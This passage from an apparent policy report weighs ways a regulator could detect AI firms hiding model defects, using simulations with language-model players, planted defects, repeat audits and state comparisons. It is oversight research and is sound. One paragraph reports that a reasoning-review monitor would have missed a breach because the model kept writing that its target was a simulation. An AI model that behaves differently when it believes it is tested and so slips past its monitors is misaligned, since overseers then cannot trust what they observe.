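| True defects at release | Fall | Stay level or rise | Stay level or rise |
| Release date | Later for models that need repair | Same or earlier | Earlier |
| Tests run | Same or more | About the same | Fewer |
| Known defects not disclosed | Fall | Rise | Fall, because firms know of fewer |
| If the program then bars concealment | Little change | True defects fall | Little change |
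| If the program then bars skipped testing | Little change | Little change | True defects fall |

Both deterrence and strategic ignorance reduce the number of undisclosed defects, so a researcher who measured only firms' honesty about known defects would confuse the two. The researcher can distinguish them by counting tests, since strategically ignorant firms test less to avoid finding defects. In practice, firms would probably repair some defects and hide others, and the researcher would need to measure how much they did of each.

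The same simulation could test the regulator's two-source estimate. In every run, the researcher could calculate the estimate from the simulated audits and employee reports, then compare it with the true number of defects. A regulator could then see how badly different kinds of concealment distort the estimate before using it on real firms.

### How many runs it would take

Suppose an unsafe release occurs in 40% of runs without audits and 30% of runs with them. A researcher would need about 356 independent runs in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. With 32 arms, the total is 11,392 runs. Each run counts as one observation, however many firms it contains, because rivals in the same run react to each other.

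Testing whether concealment cancels the benefit of audits takes more runs, because the researcher has to compare the effect of audits when concealment is barred with their effect when it is allowed. If audits cut unsafe releases by ten percentage points with concealment barred and had no effect with it allowed, detecting the difference would take about 730 runs in each of the four arms.

Repeated runs of one language model are not a sample of firms, and using several models helps less than the total number of runs suggests. If a researcher split 356 runs equally between four models, and results from the same model had a correlation of just 0.1, the runs would provide about as much information as 36 independent ones for estimating how often players in general release unsafe systems. If every model played in every arm of the experiment, the researcher could compare each model's behavior across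 arms, but the result would still be based on only four models rather than on companies.

### Making the simulation reproduce a known result

Dave and colleagues acknowledge that validating simulations of this kind is still an open problem. Gujarat's audit reform could serve as a first test. A researcher could tune the simulation to match the factories under the old system, then add the reform without retuning and see whether false reports fall sharply while compliance barely rises.

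The simulation should also reproduce a disappointing result. Doubling inspections at Gujarat's factories did little for compliance, so doubling them in the simulation should do little too. A simulation in which every policy worked would pass the first test but fail this one. The researcher should decide in advance how closely the results must match, because otherwise it would be tempting to count almost any fall in false reports as a success.

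The Gujarat results contain little evidence about hiding or skipped testing, but American air pollution data could help with both. Simulated polluters who know the EPA's monitoring dates should pollute slightly less on those days, especially when they are close to the legal limit. Simulated officials who run their own monitors should sometimes shut them down when they expect bad air, as officials seem to have done in 14 metropolitan areas.

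A simulation that passed all these tests would deserve more trust than one that passed none. But factories and local officials weren't racing to launch a product, so the researcher would still have to assume that players who respond realistically to pollution rules would also respond realistically to a rival's launch.

### Planting defects

A regulator could plant known defects to estimate how many real ones auditors miss. Suppose engineers add 20 defects to a model's test copies, which are never sold, and auditors find 12 of the 20, or 60%. If the same auditors also find 18 real defects, the estimated total of real defects is 18 / 0.6 = 30. With only 20 planted defects, the auditors' true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put the real total between about 22 and 50. Planted defects may also be easier to find than natural ones.

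Planting known defects would directly measure the share of defects an auditor finds, which Feinstein's method doesn't do. The regulator then wouldn't need to rely on a mathematical assumption to estimate that share. If auditor A found 60% of planted defects and reported defects in 30% of real models, about half of those models were defective, provided that A was equally good at finding real defects.

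Anthropic has similarly tested its own monitoring systems on breaches it already knew about. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the breach that worried the company most, because the model had repeatedly written that its target was a simulation.

Planting defects in test copies measures auditors' skill, not a firm's honesty. To test honesty, a regulator could ask an outside researcher to report a genuine weakness through the firm's ordinary channels, then check whether the firm recorded it, repaired it, and disclosed it on time. The regulator would know what the firm had learned and when, so it could tell withholding from a failure to notice. Firms that knew about such checks might start handling every outside report properly, which would be useful in itself, but they could still hide what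 their own testers found.

### Repeating audits at random

Random back-checks like Gujarat's could also help the regulator estimate the total number of defects. A second team would repeat some audits without seeing the first team's findings, and the regulator would base its estimate on how much the two sets of findings overlap. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could run these repeat audits. It would be modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms and would have the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

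But both teams would depend on the firm for access. If it withheld the same records from both, they would miss the same defects and agree closely, and the estimate would be too low. Repeat audits should therefore be better at exposing careless auditors than dishonest firms, except at the highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues describe.

### Comparing states

The effects of American states' AI laws will be hard to measure by comparing states, even though the laws are being introduced at different times and researchers have used such differences to study whistleblower rewards. The same few developers will come under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a developer will usually release the same model across the country. If Illinois's audits make a model safer, people in Texas will get the safer model too, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

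Even a clean comparison would involve too few firms. Suppose there were six developers and a new law covered three of them. There are 20 ways to choose three firms from six. The most favourable result possible would be for all three covered firms to improve more than the other three, and chance alone would produce that one time in 20. Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction raises the probability to one in ten, so this comparison could never pass a two-sided test at the 5% level.

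Counting releases instead of firms doesn't help much. If the six firms each released five models a year, they would take nearly 24 years to produce the 712 releases needed to distinguish a 40% rate from a 30% rate. Releases from the same firm also aren't independent.

Other events will also affect the results. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its records within two days. If a new law had taken effect that month, a researcher might have credited it with the discoveries, or blamed it for an apparent rise in incidents.

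A state could learn more from a few firms by randomising within each one. Several months before release, it could draw lots to decide which of a firm's planned models would face a thorough audit, and tell the firm the result. After release, independent teams would examine all the models equally closely. If the models chosen for audit had fewer defects, the firm's expectation of an audit was probably the reason. But the firm might have moved engineers to those models from the others, making the others more dangerous. The comparison would then exaggerate the benefit, so the state would also need to check whether the unaudited models were worse than the firm's earlier releases.
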